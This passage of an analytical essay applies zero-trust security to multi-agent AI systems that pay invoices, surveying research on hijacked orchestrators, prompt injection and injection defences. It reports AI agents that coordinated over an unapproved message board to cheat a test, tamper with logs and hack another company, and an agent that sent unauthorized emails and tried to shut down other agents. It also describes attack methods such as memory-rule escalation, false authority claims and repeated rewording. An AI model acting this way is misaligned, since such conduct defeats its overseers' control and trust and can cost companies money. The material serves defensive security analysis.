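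*D* = min(*r* × *t* × *m*, *L* − *s*, *V*)

Here *r* is the number of payments a minute, *t* the minutes remaining, *m* the limit on each payment, *L* the limit for the job, *s* the amount already spent, and *V* the value of the unpaid invoices. A term belongs in the formula only if the payments software enforces it. *V* counts, for example, only if the software matches each payment to an unpaid invoice and refuses to pay the same invoice twice. Adding the limits one at a time shows how much each contributes:

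| Limits that the payments software enforces | Most that the agents can pay after 14:20 |
|---|---|
| $20,000 a payment, one payment a minute | 160 × $20,000 = $3,200,000 |
| As above, with $250,000 for the whole job | $250,000 − $90,000 = $160,000 |
| As above, and each payment must settle an unpaid invoice | $140,000 |
| As above, and a person must approve payments over $10,000 | $58,000 without approval |

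The last row assumes that five of the twelve invoices are over $10,000 and total $82,000. Invoice 1187, at $18,400, is one of them, so Instruction B would go to a person, who might not know about the dispute.

With only the limits in the first row, the amount the agents can pay out depends heavily on how quickly someone notices the hijacking. If the company detects it at 15:00 and stops the agents at once, they will have paid out at most $800,000. If it can't revoke a token that is valid for another hour, they can pay out a further $1,200,000. The limit for the whole job is worth having because it makes this delay much less important.

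These figures are upper limits. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, because the finance manager wanted the agents to pay most of the $140,000. If the only disputed invoices are 1187 and another for $6,100, the agents can wrongly pay $24,500. But the company can't calculate this smaller figure beforehand, because it is relying on the orchestrator to find the disputes.

The bound also has to cover every subagent that the orchestrator can instruct. As long as no agent can change the bank accounts on file, all the money goes to real suppliers. If a records subagent can change those accounts, and the payments software doesn't hold payments to recently changed accounts, the attacker could receive the full $140,000. A company that calculated a separate figure for each subagent would miss this risk, because the records subagent can't pay anyone and its own figure would be zero.

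Adding up payments doesn't reveal all the damage a hijacked orchestrator can do. It could leave genuine invoices unpaid, disclose what it has read in the mailbox, or leave something behind that makes the next job less safe. Mao and colleagues describe a run of this last kind with GPT-5.6-Sol as orchestrator. Over three sessions, a user had it add a harmless rule to a memory file, then had it widen the rule so that agents would skip permission checks on system directories, and finally asked it to display a protected system file. The orchestrator did not read the protected file, so anyone who looked only at the final answer would have counted the run as safe. But the rule about skipping checks stayed in memory, and no subagent removed or weakened it.

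### How often agents obey a compromised peer

The damage bound assumes that the payments subagent will do anything it is able to do. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but several experiments have found that models carry out such requests more readily when another agent passes them on.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. A user asked the agents to look at a web page containing an attack, which succeeded if the agents ran the attacker's program. Across five arrangements of agents, the attack succeeded in an average of 45% to 64% of runs. Familiar forms of prompt injection, tested for comparison, succeeded in at most 1%.

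The contrast is clearest with GPT-4o, which refused 72% of the time when the user asked for the harmful action directly and never carried it out. In the web attack, groups of agents running on GPT-4o carried it out in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the arrangement. Besides coming from a different sender, the attack disguised its purpose, whereas the direct request was openly harmful, so some of the difference must come from the disguise.

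Triedman and colleagues also found that one subagent's refusal doesn't necessarily stop the others. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. In other runs, a coding agent labelled the code as malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

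In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) came closer to changing only the sender. They tried three ways to get 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to install malware: a user's prompt, a document the agent retrieved, and a request from another agent that had read such a document.

| Route | Models that installed the malware at least once |
|---|---|
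| User's prompt | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Request from another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Lupinacci and colleagues ran six versions of the prompt up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded, so these figures don't measure how often models obeyed. The finding that models obey a peer after refusing someone else also rests on only three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the document, and Llama 4 resisted both the document and the user. The other 15 models gave way by every route. A more informative result is that the most effective version of the prompt worked on all 18 models when it came through a peer, while the most effective version in a document worked on about 14.

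In this set-up, the receiving agent's only job was to execute the calling agent's instructions and return the output, so it may have obeyed because of that role. Many real subagents have much the same job, so the result still matters to companies, but it is weaker evidence that models trust other AI systems simply because they are AI.

Lupinacci and colleagues then replaced the general tool with one that could only test a network connection. Requests from a peer failed on GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the receiving model passed only the network address to the tool. Attacks by the user and through a document still worked. When they tried a file-search tool that can also run other programs, the peer attack succeeded again on all three models. Restricting the tool helped where the models' own judgment hadn't, provided the tool could do only its intended task.

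Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, separated the effect of a peer's approval from the effect of disguise. They wrote 30 harmful requests and reworded each as routine work. A request to send $5,000 to an attacker, for example, became an instruction to process a vendor payment for an invoice. Some requests went directly to a model called the executor. Others went through a planner, which turned them into steps, and the executor's standing prompt then described the task as validated and approved by the planner. The percentages show how often the executor complied:

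| What the executor received | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Request reworded as routine work | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Planner's output for the reworded request, as an ordinary message | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Planner's output for the openly harmful request, as an approved task | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
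| Planner's output for the reworded request, as an approved task | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

The third and fifth rows differ only in the claim of approval. The claim raised compliance by 15.6 percentage points for DeepSeek-Chat and 11.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardly affected GPT-4o-mini, and lowered compliance by 16.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, so not all models defer to a peer. Rewording the request had a more consistent effect, which held for GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek when Liu and colleagues added 84 scenarios based on other researchers' tests.

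A cautious planner can protect the executor, but in this experiment it did so mainly by refusing, which a hijacked orchestrator would not do. With GPT-4o-mini as executor and Claude Haiku 4.5 as planner, compliance was 6.3% when the planner refused and 78.6% when it produced steps, compared with 64.4% for the reworded requests on their own. Some of the increase from 64.4% to 78.6% may be due to selection, since the planner presumably refused the requests that looked worst.

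The exact percentages deserve little weight. The executors had no real tools, so the experiment measured only their willingness to act. A language model scored the outputs. Two other models rescored some of them and found 13 to 28 points less compliance, though the conditions ranked in the same order. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a reworded request may no longer read as harmful, in which case a model that complies has not ignored any suspicion.

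None of these rates describes the strongest models available in October 2026. Mao and colleagues used more recent models, but they studied trust in the opposite direction. In one of their cases, the subagent that gave the safer response could only describe the configuration, while the orchestrator gave the risky subagent the role, scope and permission to write poisoned guidance into persistent files. Newer models may well refuse more of the malware that Lupinacci and colleagues used, but they would have less reason to refuse Instruction B, which looks like routine work.

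### Whether the subagent should doubt its orchestrator

"Never trust, always verify" can mean two things when applied to agents. On the infrastructure reading, the company's systems don't grant a request just because it came from the orchestrator. Code in front of the payments software checks every call, whether or not the subagent trusts the orchestrator. On the doubting-subagent reading, the model inside the subagent should question the orchestrator's instructions and refuse those that seem wrong.

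An argument from the infrastructure reading to the doubting subagent might go as follows:

1. An attacker may control any component of the system.
2. The orchestrator is a component, and an exposed one, because it reads mail from outside the company.
3. The fact that an instruction came from the orchestrator is therefore not a sufficient reason to carry it out.
4. The subagent decides whether to turn the instruction into a tool call.
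5. The subagent should therefore look for some further reason before making the call.

The argument fails at its last step because the further reason can come from elsewhere. In Google's BeyondCorp, an access proxy checks the employee and the laptop, and nobody expects the finance application to check whether the accountant using it can be trusted. Zero trust requires some check that the orchestrator can't influence. If the payments software refuses any change to bank details, Instruction A fails even when the subagent trusts the orchestrator completely.

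The case for having a subagent question its instructions is stronger when the infrastructure has nothing more to check, as with Instruction B. A model that reads English might at least request confirmation that someone has looked for disputes.

But the subagent is badly placed to judge the answer, because it hasn't seen the email thread or, in many systems, the manager's request. An instruction that looks odd to the subagent may make sense to an orchestrator that has read forty emails, and a harmful one may look ordinary. Sending the subagent the manager's own words, as the company would for a policy model, reduces this problem. The subagent's ignorance also has an advantage, because the attacker has had no direct chance to influence a subagent that hasn't read the poisoned email. That advantage shrinks if the orchestrator copies parts of the email into its instructions.

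A subagent that doubts the orchestrator also creates extra work. Suppose one instruction in 1,000 is malicious, and the subagent questions 90% of the malicious ones and 5% of the legitimate ones. It will raise about 55 false alarms for every attack it catches. If each alarm goes to the finance manager, she will soon start approving the flagged instructions without reading them.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) offers some evidence of this cost from a game in which an agent could pay to verify a teammate's work. The experiment used six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agent that never learned to trust its teammate lost in every scenario with adversity, and 99% of its deaths came from a penalty for indecision. This shows how an agent can do badly without ever trusting the wrong party, but the researchers had built the penalty into the rules, so the result doesn't show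 how much indecision would cost a company paying invoices.

The usual reply is that the subagent should question only instructions that could do serious harm. It could pay a small invoice from a regular supplier without checking, but ask about a new bank account. This is reasonable, and it would make Instruction A stand out even without a rule against it. It would not catch Instruction B if payments of $18,400 are common.

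Learning whom to trust isn't a complete solution either. In the same game, the four more capable models checked a reliable partner about 60% to 85% less often than when they had no history to go on. This saves effort when the partner is honest, but an orchestrator may send correct instructions for hours before it opens the poisoned email, and by then the subagent has largely stopped checking.

The hardest objection to answer is that an attacker can still persuade a model that doubts its instructions. In an additional test, Liu and colleagues replaced the statement that the planner had validated the task with an instruction to evaluate it independently, and compliance fell sharply. This is encouraging for a company that wants a more sceptical subagent, but it also means that a few words can change how sceptical the subagent is, and the hijacked orchestrator writes much of what the subagent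 reads. Lupinacci and colleagues warn that language models acting as judges of other models could share their weaknesses. Using a different model for the subagent might help a little, but one version of their prompt worked on all 18 models.

Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose the subagent refuses a harmful instruction 90% of the time, and the orchestrator rewords the instruction after each refusal. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 18 succeeds is

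1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, and the company could stop the job after the second refusal, which would help a great deal. But code outside the subagent would have to count the refusals, which is the kind of check recommended under the infrastructure reading.

Telling the subagent to question strange instructions still seems worthwhile. It takes little effort, and a subagent that catches nine attacks in ten reduces the expected loss. It doesn't reduce the largest possible loss, because the subagent might miss the most damaging attack. The company should therefore encourage the subagent to question instructions, but calculate the largest possible loss as if it always obeyed.

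### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Before any company writes a prompt for a subagent, the model's developer has already influenced how far it defers to an orchestrator. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic uses the document in training but warns that a model's behaviour might not always match it.

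The constitution calls the parties whose instructions Claude should act on "principals". They are Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products with Claude) and users. A party's role in the conversation determines whether it counts as an operator or a user, even if it is a program rather than a person. When one Claude model instructs others, it therefore acts as an operator, a user or both towards its subagents. The orchestrator should treat the subagents' replies as information and need not obey any instructions they contain.

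The rule about replies helps against attacks like the one in Triedman and colleagues' experiment, where hostile text reached the orchestrator through a subagent's report. The rule about instructions helps less against a hijacked orchestrator, because it gives the orchestrator authority based on its position. Under zero trust, a company's infrastructure should not grant authority on that basis.

Anthropic wants Claude to treat an operator like a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted" employer. Claude can follow an unusual instruction without a stated reason if a legitimate business might plausibly have one, but it should give less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm increases. A Claude subagent following this guidance would probably need more context before carrying out Instruction A, since a false change of bank details could be expensive. It would probably carry out Instruction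 B, as most careful employees would.

The orchestrator might also relay an approval, such as "the finance manager has approved this change". Anthropic discusses a similar case, in which a user's message contains text supposedly from the operator. Without verification, Claude should be wary of trusting that text more than it trusts the user. Claude can be less wary of a request for more caution, because it would follow that request from the user anyway. By the same reasoning, a subagent should trust a relayed approval no more than it trusts the orchestrator. It needs less proof for "the manager says not to pay invoice 1187" than for "the manager says to pay it", although a hijacked orchestrator could also use the first message to hold up a genuine payment.

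OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a "chain of command" to govern how a model should prioritize and reconcile multiple instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the chain as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists the levels as root, system, developer and user, and links to a version of the Model Spec dated December 18, 2025.

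Both developers rank instructions by role. With an OpenAI model, the authority of the orchestrator's instruction would presumably depend on the level at which the company's software delivers it. If the software delivers it as a user message, the model has little way to tell that it came from an orchestrator with forty emails in its context. The company could deliver the finance manager's request at a higher level than the orchestrator's instructions, so that the subagent would know to follow the request if the two conflicted. But Instruction B doesn't visibly conflict with a request to pay the undisputed October invoices.

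Anthropic expects to provide more detailed guidance on multi-agent systems. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the constitution for giving too little consideration to communication between agents and between models. The constitution's paragraph on orchestrators addresses some of that criticism, but it doesn't cover what a subagent should do when a genuine principal has started following someone else's instructions.

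### OpenAI's agents and the unsanctioned message board

A damage bound is only reliable if the company knows every route that its agents can use to communicate or act. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents at OpenAI used a shared "message board", which OpenAI had not approved as a communication route, to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The hack lasted several days. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organization METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises independently investigating what the agents had done.

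The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In a separate summary, Greenblatt says they developed a way to cheat on any of its tasks within four hours. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used the board, although each ran in a separate sandbox.

The sandboxes were supposed to separate the agents, much as checkpoints separate the parts of a zero-trust network. But a policy enforcement point can check only what passes through it, so a message that an agent reads on an unapproved board skips the usual checks, and the enterprise can't secure communication over that board if it doesn't know about it.

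The same thing could happen on a smaller scale with the October invoices. Suppose the orchestrator and the payments subagent can both write to the folder where the subagent leaves its reports. The company requires a signature on every instruction between them, but nobody thought of the folder as a way to send instructions. The hijacked orchestrator saves a note there asking for payment of invoice 1187. The signature check doesn't cover files in the folder, so the subagent reads the unverified note while preparing a report.

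The check in front of the payments software would still apply, because the subagent has to call that software to pay anyone. The $140,000 bound therefore holds even if the agents have an unknown message channel, but not if they have an unknown route to the money. This is a strong reason to calculate the bound from what agents can do rather than from what they can tell one another. OpenAI's agents could affect another company's systems as well as exchange messages, so watching the board alone would not have contained them.

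The company should therefore look for places that one agent can write to and another can read, including shared folders, calendars, code repositories and long-term memory. It can give each agent separate storage wherever the work allows, and put an enforcement point in front of whatever they must share. It should also keep its logs where no agent can alter them. To find routes it has missed, it can run a test from inside each agent's sandbox and record everything the agent can reach.

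## Why valid credentials do not settle what an instruction is for

A damage bound limits how much a hijacked orchestrator can pay out, but doesn't distinguish wrong payments from right ones. Instruction B has passed every credential check so far, even though the finance manager asked the agents not to pay disputed invoices.

### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on credentials here has four premises:

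1. A zero-trust decision depends on attributes that a system can verify separately from the wording of the request, such as the sender's identity, the amount and the time.
2. Whether an instruction is acceptable often depends on its meaning and on the user's purpose.
3. No issuer of credentials can certify that purpose in advance for every case.
4. A model that judges the meaning of an instruction reads it through the same channel that an attacker can write to.

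The first three premises are enough to support the conclusion that credential checks cannot settle whether an agent should carry out an instruction. The fourth rules out the obvious fix, having a language model read each instruction and decide.

A little notation makes the core of the argument exact. Let *a*(*q*) stand for the verified attributes of a request *q*, and *f* for the company's policy, so the decision is *f*(*a*(*q*)). If two requests have the same attributes, the policy has to treat them alike:

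*a*(*q*₁) = *a*(*q*₂) ⇒ *f*(*a*(*q*₁)) = *f*(*a*(*q*₂))

Suppose invoices 1163 and 1187 come from the same supplier, for the same amount, in October, and both have matching purchase orders, but only 1187 is disputed. Apart from the invoice numbers, the payments software has no data that distinguishes them, so a policy that pays 1163 will also pay 1187, however elaborate the policy is. To treat them differently, the software needs another attribute, whether the invoice is disputed, from a source the attacker can't influence.

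### What NIST's trust algorithm takes into account

The policy engine reaches a decision using what Rose and colleagues call the trust algorithm. The algorithm takes five kinds of input: the request and the software making it, a database of users and programs with their privileges, a database of devices and their condition, the requirements of the resource, and intelligence about current threats. None of these directly describes what the requester is trying to achieve.

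The algorithm can still be fairly flexible. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition, while a score-based one adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold. A singular algorithm judges each request alone, while a contextual one also considers what the requester has done recently. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms where the infrastructure allows them. When a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day, a contextual algorithm may raise an alert if that employee opens more than 100 in a day.

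Zero trust can therefore respond to behaviour as well as to credentials. But a system can count the records an employee requests without knowing why the employee wants them. An employee who copied 25 extra records a day for an attacker would stay under the threshold, and after twenty working days the attacker would have 500. Rose and colleagues think a contextual algorithm can help even when an attacker stays close to normal requests, but the algorithm needs some deviation to detect. Instruction A probably deviates, because few companies change a supplier's bank details in the middle of a payment run, while Instruction B is just another October payment.

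NIST's description does not rule out adding another input, such as a language model's assessment of whether the instruction fits the user's request. The first premise would then be false for a company that added one, and the dispute would be about whether the attacker can influence the model's assessment.

A company that does this should avoid folding the opinion into a score. Suppose it gives identity a weight of 0.4, software integrity 0.3, past behaviour 0.2 and the model's opinion 0.1, and allows any request that scores at least 0.8. Instruction A gets full marks for identity and integrity, 0.9 for behaviour and zero for purpose:

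0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.88

A hijacked orchestrator has excellent credentials. In a weighted total, these make up for an instruction's bad purpose, so the instruction passes even though the model rated it entirely contrary to the manager's request. Making purpose a separate criterion that every request must meet avoids this.

### Purposes that software can check against records

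Some purposes are easy to turn into attributes. Ordinary code can check an invoice's date and purchase order against the company's own records, and if the company kept the register of disputes suggested earlier, code could check the manager's remaining condition too. The records a company keeps therefore partly determine how often an instruction's acceptability depends on its meaning.

An experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, illustrates how the user's purpose can change whether the same action is acceptable. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails and gave them to an email assistant that could send replies. The emails in each pair had the same body except for one clause. In one version, a member of a contracts department claimed that company policy had pre-authorized the assistant to send acknowledgments, while the other said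 only that an automated reply would be fine. Sending a reply was wrong if the user had asked the assistant to summarize the mail, but right if the user had asked it to reply.

The table gives the share of cases in which the assistant sent a reply. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection.

| Model | User asked for a summary, neutral email | User asked for a summary, email claims authority | User asked for a reply, neutral email | User asked for a reply, email claims authority |
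|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim of authority made little difference, since both models often sent a reply the user hadn't asked for even when nobody was deceiving them. Least privilege can settle some questions of purpose. A task grant would have prevented these replies, because a policy model that read only "summarize" could have withheld the right to send anything.

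Valid credentials settle less when the user permits an action only under a condition. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The assistant may pay approved refunds, so the only open question is whether the department head approved this one, which the assistant's credentials don't show.

### Why nobody can certify every purpose in advance

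Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer an informal argument that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. They borrow from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy on which a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type it is, and under what conditions the sender may pass it on. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

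1. For any action a policy blocks, there is some set of circumstances that would make the action appropriate.
2. An attacker can claim that those circumstances hold, for instance by inventing an approval.
3. An agent with no independent evidence can't tell the invented approval from a real one.
4. If the policy accepts such claims, the attack succeeds. If it rejects them, it also rejects the true ones.

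The argument depends heavily on the agent having no independent evidence, but a company can often supply some. The department head could sign approvals with a key that the refund software recognizes, and the software could then ignore any claim of approval in the email. The company can do the same for disputes, changes of bank details, and other known risks.

It can't cover in advance every claim that might matter. Users also delegate in casual language, so the limits of a task may become clear only as the work goes on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that agents were more vulnerable to requests outside their task when they had no history with the user to rely on. When one message contained several requests, agents treated permission for one as permission for another in up to 65% of cases. A supplier's email that asks a legitimate question about an invoice and also mentions a new bank account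 could exploit this.

Approving a source doesn't certify what it will contain later. *Caging the Agents (2026)*, which proposes a zero-trust design for AI agents in healthcare, recounts a case in which an outsider persuaded an agent to write a "constitution" with him. The agent's memory linked to the document, which the outsider could still edit. He later added "holidays" that prescribed certain behaviour, and the agent sent unauthorized emails and tried to shut down other agents. A credential proving that the agent was reading the document it had agreed to follow would not have shown that the additions were safe.

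So the third premise is true, and a company cannot have a certificate for every purpose. But a company that mainly fears losing money may need certificates for only a few of them.

### Control and data planes

To keep attackers from writing to the channel in which decisions are made, Rose and colleagues recommend that zero-trust systems separate two kinds of traffic. The data plane carries the organization's work, such as the records an employee downloads. The control plane carries the messages that the policy engine, the policy administrator and the enforcement points use to allow or close connections. Ordinary laptops and applications have no direct access to the control plane. Even if an employee writes "grant this user full access" in a file, the policy engine will never receive those words as a command.

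A language model has no division between commands and documents, because it reads both as one sequence of text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* says it is useful to put markers around a document and to give the model warnings, but that these measures do not create "a hard security boundary".

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that perfect protection is impossible inside such a model. A model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the word "pay" gets the same embedding whether the manager or the attacker wrote it. Suppose someone has to guess from the model's internal numbers whether a piece of text came from a trusted source, and that trusted and untrusted text are equally common. The lowest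 possible error rate is

*P* = ½(1 − *TV*)

*TV* is the total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. If *TV* is 0.98, even the best guesser will be wrong 1% of the time.

The formula is standard, but the claim that *TV* must be below 1 is the doubtful step. It is obviously true for the initial embeddings. But a model acts on later internal states, which also reflect a word's position and surroundings, and Pant and colleagues assume that *TV* is below 1 for those states. They also argue that no finite amount of training can guarantee correct behaviour for the endless ways of encoding the same content. That is a good reason not to expect a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that attacks will succeed often.

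Pant and colleagues exempt three kinds of design from their result. One processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders. Another structurally prevents untrusted text from affecting certain parts of the computation. The third puts the decision in an external policy engine that the model doesn't control, as zero trust already recommends for the payments software.

Google has built part of such an arrangement around its Gemini assistant. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, classifiers scan incoming emails and web pages, and the model also checks for signs of injection. Because no detector catches every attempt, fixed rules outside the model restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to. Text in an email can't alter those rules, so Gemini has something close to a control plane for outgoing links.

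An external policy engine must be either ordinary code or a language model, and neither can fully settle what an instruction is for. Ordinary code can compare an address with a list, but it can't judge whether a payment serves the manager's purpose unless someone has recorded that purpose. A language model can read both the manager's request and the instruction, but it also reads anything an attacker has put into the instruction.

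### Training models to keep instructions and data apart

Several research groups have tried to train models to make the separation. Most tests of this work use AgentDojo, the collection of tasks that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent attempt to separate trusted from untrusted text. Software puts the two in different types of message, and a well-written program library prevents an attacker from using the untrusted text to change its type. The model still has to learn to treat the two types differently, whereas in NIST's control plane the network itself keeps the messages apart.

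Meta-SecAlign learned to ignore injected instructions by comparing pairs of answers to a document that contained one. In each pair, one answer did the user's task and the other obeyed the injection. Training rewarded the first answer but also penalized the model for departing too far from the original, undefended model's behavior on the same text. Because the original model often obeyed injections, this penalty limited the improvement.

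Chen and colleagues changed the point of comparison. An ideal model would respond to the injected document exactly as the original model responds to the clean one:

*π*ideal(*y* | *x*injected) = *π*original(*y* | *x*clean)

Here *π* is the probability that a model gives the answer *y* to the input *x*. Nobody has the ideal model, but the researchers inserted the injections themselves, so they have the clean version of every document and can calculate the right-hand side. They also trained on much stronger attacks, which they found by searching through up to 240 injections for each example and keeping the best.

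Results from this and related work are much better than those of earlier defences:

| Defence | Attack | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts per task | 78.8% |
| SecPO with stronger training attacks | AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts per task | 8.8% |
| SecOPD | An adaptive attack called PISmith | 9.0% |
| PIPETTE | Standard attacks on AgentDojo | Under 0.5% on average |
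| PIPETTE | About 250 rewrites, against 40 known weak spots | Up to 10% |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable. Chen and colleagues report no noticeable loss of ordinary ability on nine benchmarks, and say their 27-billion-parameter model matches the security of OpenAI's far larger GPT-5.5. *SecOPD (2026)* explicitly does not claim to solve prompt injection and warns that future attacks may break its model.

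Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) describes PIPETTE, developed by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They found that more training attacks can produce a weaker defence. One automated tool collected 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another collected 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each set, then tried three attacks that neither version had seen. The most successful attack hijacked the model trained on the larger set in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with at most 11 for the model trained on the smaller set. The researchers suspect that the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so PIPETTE rewards its attacker for finding new techniques. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. Companies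 choosing a product therefore have reason to be wary when a vendor advertises how many attacks it trained on.

The gap between the two PIPETTE figures also shows that a defence that stops nearly every standard attack may still fail against someone who keeps trying. The attacker in the October example can't see what the orchestrator does with each email, so making 800 attempts on the live system would be difficult. But if the company uses a model that anyone can download, the attacker can test emails on a private copy and send only the one that worked.

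These defences also work only when the trusted text is specified in advance. Chen and colleagues exclude cases in which the agent must work out from context which text to trust, or should follow instructions in a document because they fit the user's request. *SecOPD* has the same limitation. Many working agents face such cases. For example, if a colleague emails "please hold 1187 until I have spoken to the supplier", the orchestrator should hold invoice 1187, even though the instruction is in an email.

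### When the attacker supplies a fact

The poisoned email states that invoice 1187 is ready to pay, and it doesn't need to contain an order. An orchestrator that has learned never to follow instructions from email could still believe the statement and act on the manager's own instruction to pay undisputed invoices. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)* describes separating instructions from data as a key research problem, but predicts that separation alone would not be enough, because false data can still corrupt the details of a tool call.

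Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and reject the separation as the wrong goal. They argue that defences should judge whether an action is appropriate in its context. They tested whether two of Meta's injection detectors could tell which of the emails described earlier falsely claimed authority. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test was slightly unfair, since the detectors are designed to find injected commands and were given only the email, without the user's request. But it shows that a company can't rely on them to catch false claims of authority.

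Researchers built an automated attacker that manipulated the apparent circumstances of a request, such as who sent it or who had approved it. It succeeded against an email assistant 96.7% of the time, while a fixed set of attacks had worked less than 1% of the time. A company that tested only with the fixed set would have concluded that its orchestrator was almost perfectly safe.

Training a model to ignore instructions in data may have side effects. Meta-SecAlign sent more unrequested replies than Llama, the model it was based on, as the earlier table shows. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked both models to summarize emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither carried out the injected instructions, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and Meta-SecAlign only 54.6%. A model that has learned to act as though the injection weren't there is less likely to mention it. Their tests used the older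 Meta-SecAlign, so SecPO may behave differently.

### Whether the gap is new

NIST described much of this problem in 2020, before companies had agents like the orchestrator. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker or insider can still misuse valid credentials, and they expect attackers who want money to seek out accounts with access to payment systems. They also warn that an attacker who can interact with a software agent that helps administer a zero-trust network could "theoretically trick" it into granting more access or performing a task on the attacker's behalf. They suggest regular retuning to reduce ordinary misjudgments by these agents, but offer no specific remedy for this kind of trick.

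The theoretical case has since become common enough for a vendor to count. *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that Ox Security, which sells software security tools, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, which give agents access to tools, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions. The company's research lead said that the agent "already has the permissions it needs". Of all the flagged components, 82% were malicious in the first version that Ox Security saw, so a check for later changes would have missed them.

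*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents (2026)* traces the confusion between data and commands through several decades of computing. In the 1990s, attackers exploited buffer overflows, in which data spills into memory that controls a program. In the 2000s, they exploited SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases, and careless websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into a query, so the database could run the visitor's text as a command. Parameterized queries fixed this by settling the query's structure before adding the visitor's text, so that the database could no longer read the text as a command. The fix works because SQL's grammar lets a parser identify which parts are commands, whereas English has no grammatical form that marks a sentence as coming from someone with authority.

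A deceived employee is the more familiar comparison. Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email, apparently from a supplier, saying that the dispute over invoice 1187 is settled. She signs in properly on a managed laptop and pays the invoice, and zero trust doesn't stop her. Companies have long managed this risk with payment limits, second approvals and phone calls to suppliers, and all three work just as well when the payer is a subagent.

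The comparison is imperfect. The clerk may believe a false email, but she is unlikely to mistake a sentence in it for an order from her manager, whereas an orchestrator sometimes makes that mistake. She might also remember the colleague who complained about the supplier last week. And an attacker can't practice on an exact copy of her, but a message that works on one copy of a model may work on the same model at many other companies. Zero trust therefore had this gap before agents existed, but agents widen it and make it easier to exploit.

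### The UK National Cyber Security Centre's position

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organizations on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the Centre's technical director for platforms research, warns security professionals against assuming that the database remedy has an equivalent for language models. He explains that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), so training and labelling try to add a distinction that the technology doesn't make.

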